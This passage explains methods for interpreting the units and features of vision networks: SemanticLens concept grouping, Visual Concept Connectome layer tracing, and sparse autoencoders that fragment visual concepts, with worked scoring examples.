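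SemanticLens can also sort units into parent categories. Its standard word list has sections such as colours, textures, animals, parts of animals, objects, scenes and food. For the class "ox", Dreyer and colleagues sorted the relevant units into breeds, kinds of work such as ploughing, and physical attributes such as horns. No breed unit matched Angus or Hereford cattle. These categories act as a small hierarchy, but the user writes them for each task and can group a plough with an ox, which WordNet's "is a" links would separate.

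Dreyer and colleagues traced each unit's contribution to a prediction backwards through the layers to find out how the network uses the units. The resulting graph for "ox" includes wheels, from the carts that oxen pull, and a unit for long fur that depends on a grass concept in the layer before. They then tested some of these associations on generated pictures without an ox, which showed a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person. When a picture showed only one of these, the network's "ox" score separated it almost perfectly from real ox images (AUC above 0.98). With all three together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of the pictures. This suggests that the background concepts affect the prediction, at least in combination.

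Averaging works poorly for polysemantic units. Suppose half of a unit's top crops show cats and half show cars, and the cat and car vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.2. The average then has a similarity of 0.77 with both, so the unit could join either group, although it belongs fully to neither. Dreyer and colleagues therefore split each unit's crops into two clusters and measure how different they are. This unit would score 0.8, where 0 means that the clusters point in the same direction. Their paper may contain a real case, since it lists the same unit number in the same layer for both "long fur" and "Indian person", unless one is a misprint.

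Dreyer and colleagues also warn that units with similar meanings may not have similar functions. Zebra stripes and boarfish stripes are similar in meaning, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may use them differently. The similarity also comes from Mobile-CLIP, so it shows how that model arranges the crops. Husky and poodle units can end up in one group even if the network under study separates the two breeds early on and never treats them alike.

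### Visual Concept Connectome

All these methods group single units. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, look for concepts in the combined activations of a layer and trace them from one layer to the next. They start with images of one class and need no other labels:

1. In the last layer under study, divide each image into regions whose cells have similar activations. Divide each region again using the activations of the layer before, and continue down to the earliest layer.
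2. Cut out the regions, set everything around them to zero and run them through the network again. For each layer, cluster the results from all images. The centre of each cluster is a concept.
3. Learn a direction for a concept in an earlier layer as TCAV does, with the concept's regions as examples.
4. Calculate whether a small step in that direction moves the activations of a later layer towards the centre of a later concept. The result is the weight of the link between them.

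Working backwards from the last layer ensures that the smaller regions lie inside the larger ones they may help to form. Kowal and colleagues traced the class "tow truck" this way in a VGG-16. Wheels and asphalt in the eighth convolutional layer contribute to "wheel on the road" in the ninth. In the last convolutional layer, the truck and its surroundings, such as roads, trees and people, both strongly influence the prediction.

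Kowal and colleagues find the step from wheels and asphalt to a wheel on the road without any measure of meaning, whereas a label-based circuit would miss it. However, their links are local derivatives and have the same limits as Massidda and Bacciu's edge weights. The concepts also come from images of one class, so tracing "bus" would produce new clusters, and someone would have to check whether its wheel concept has the same direction as the one for tow trucks. A region surrounded by zeros is also unlike any photograph the network was trained on, which could affect the clusters.

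### Concepts split into fragments

Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) found that one concept is often split across several features. One feature may cover part of a lawn and another the patch next to it, which leaves holes in both features' maps.

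They attribute this partly to the training objective, which treats every patch of an image separately. Shuffling the patches would not change the result, so training does not favour a feature that covers the whole lawn over one that covers scattered pieces of it. They split each patch's features into two sets and add a penalty to the objective. The penalty encourages neighbouring patches to have similar values for the first set, which is for large regions, and different values for the second, which is for edges and small objects.

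On artificial data with known concepts, the new version recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, a vision transformer, the best feature for each labelled class was scored by its F1 as a percentage of the F1 of a classifier trained for that class. In one common type of autoencoder, the new version raised this score from 57.5 to 65.4. However, it reconstructed the activations less accurately, mostly in fine detail. A language model, not people, rated how interpretable the features were.

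Fragments are a problem for any method that groups features. Suppose grass covers 100 cells, and four features each fire on a different 25 of them and nowhere else.

- Their maps don't overlap, so NeuroCartography's second stage would keep them apart.
- They fire on the same images, so a co-activation graph would probably link them.
- Each has an IoU and a recall score of 0.25 for "grass", so all four would get that label. With ten features of 10 cells each, the recall score would be 0.1, and none would pass a cut-off of 0.2.

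A group of four "grass" features could also look like four grass detectors when it is really one detector split across four features. Removing one would leave three quarters of the lawn covered and might hardly affect the network. Scoring the union of the four masks can reveal the split. Here the union's IoU is 1, four times that of any single feature, whereas the union of four copies of the same detector would score no higher than one copy.

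Mencattini and colleagues didn't test convolutional units, which come from ordinary training rather than from an autoencoder. But the masks of these units can have holes too, because the 0.5% threshold keeps only their strongest cells. Scoring the union would take little computation, since Network Dissection has already produced the masks.
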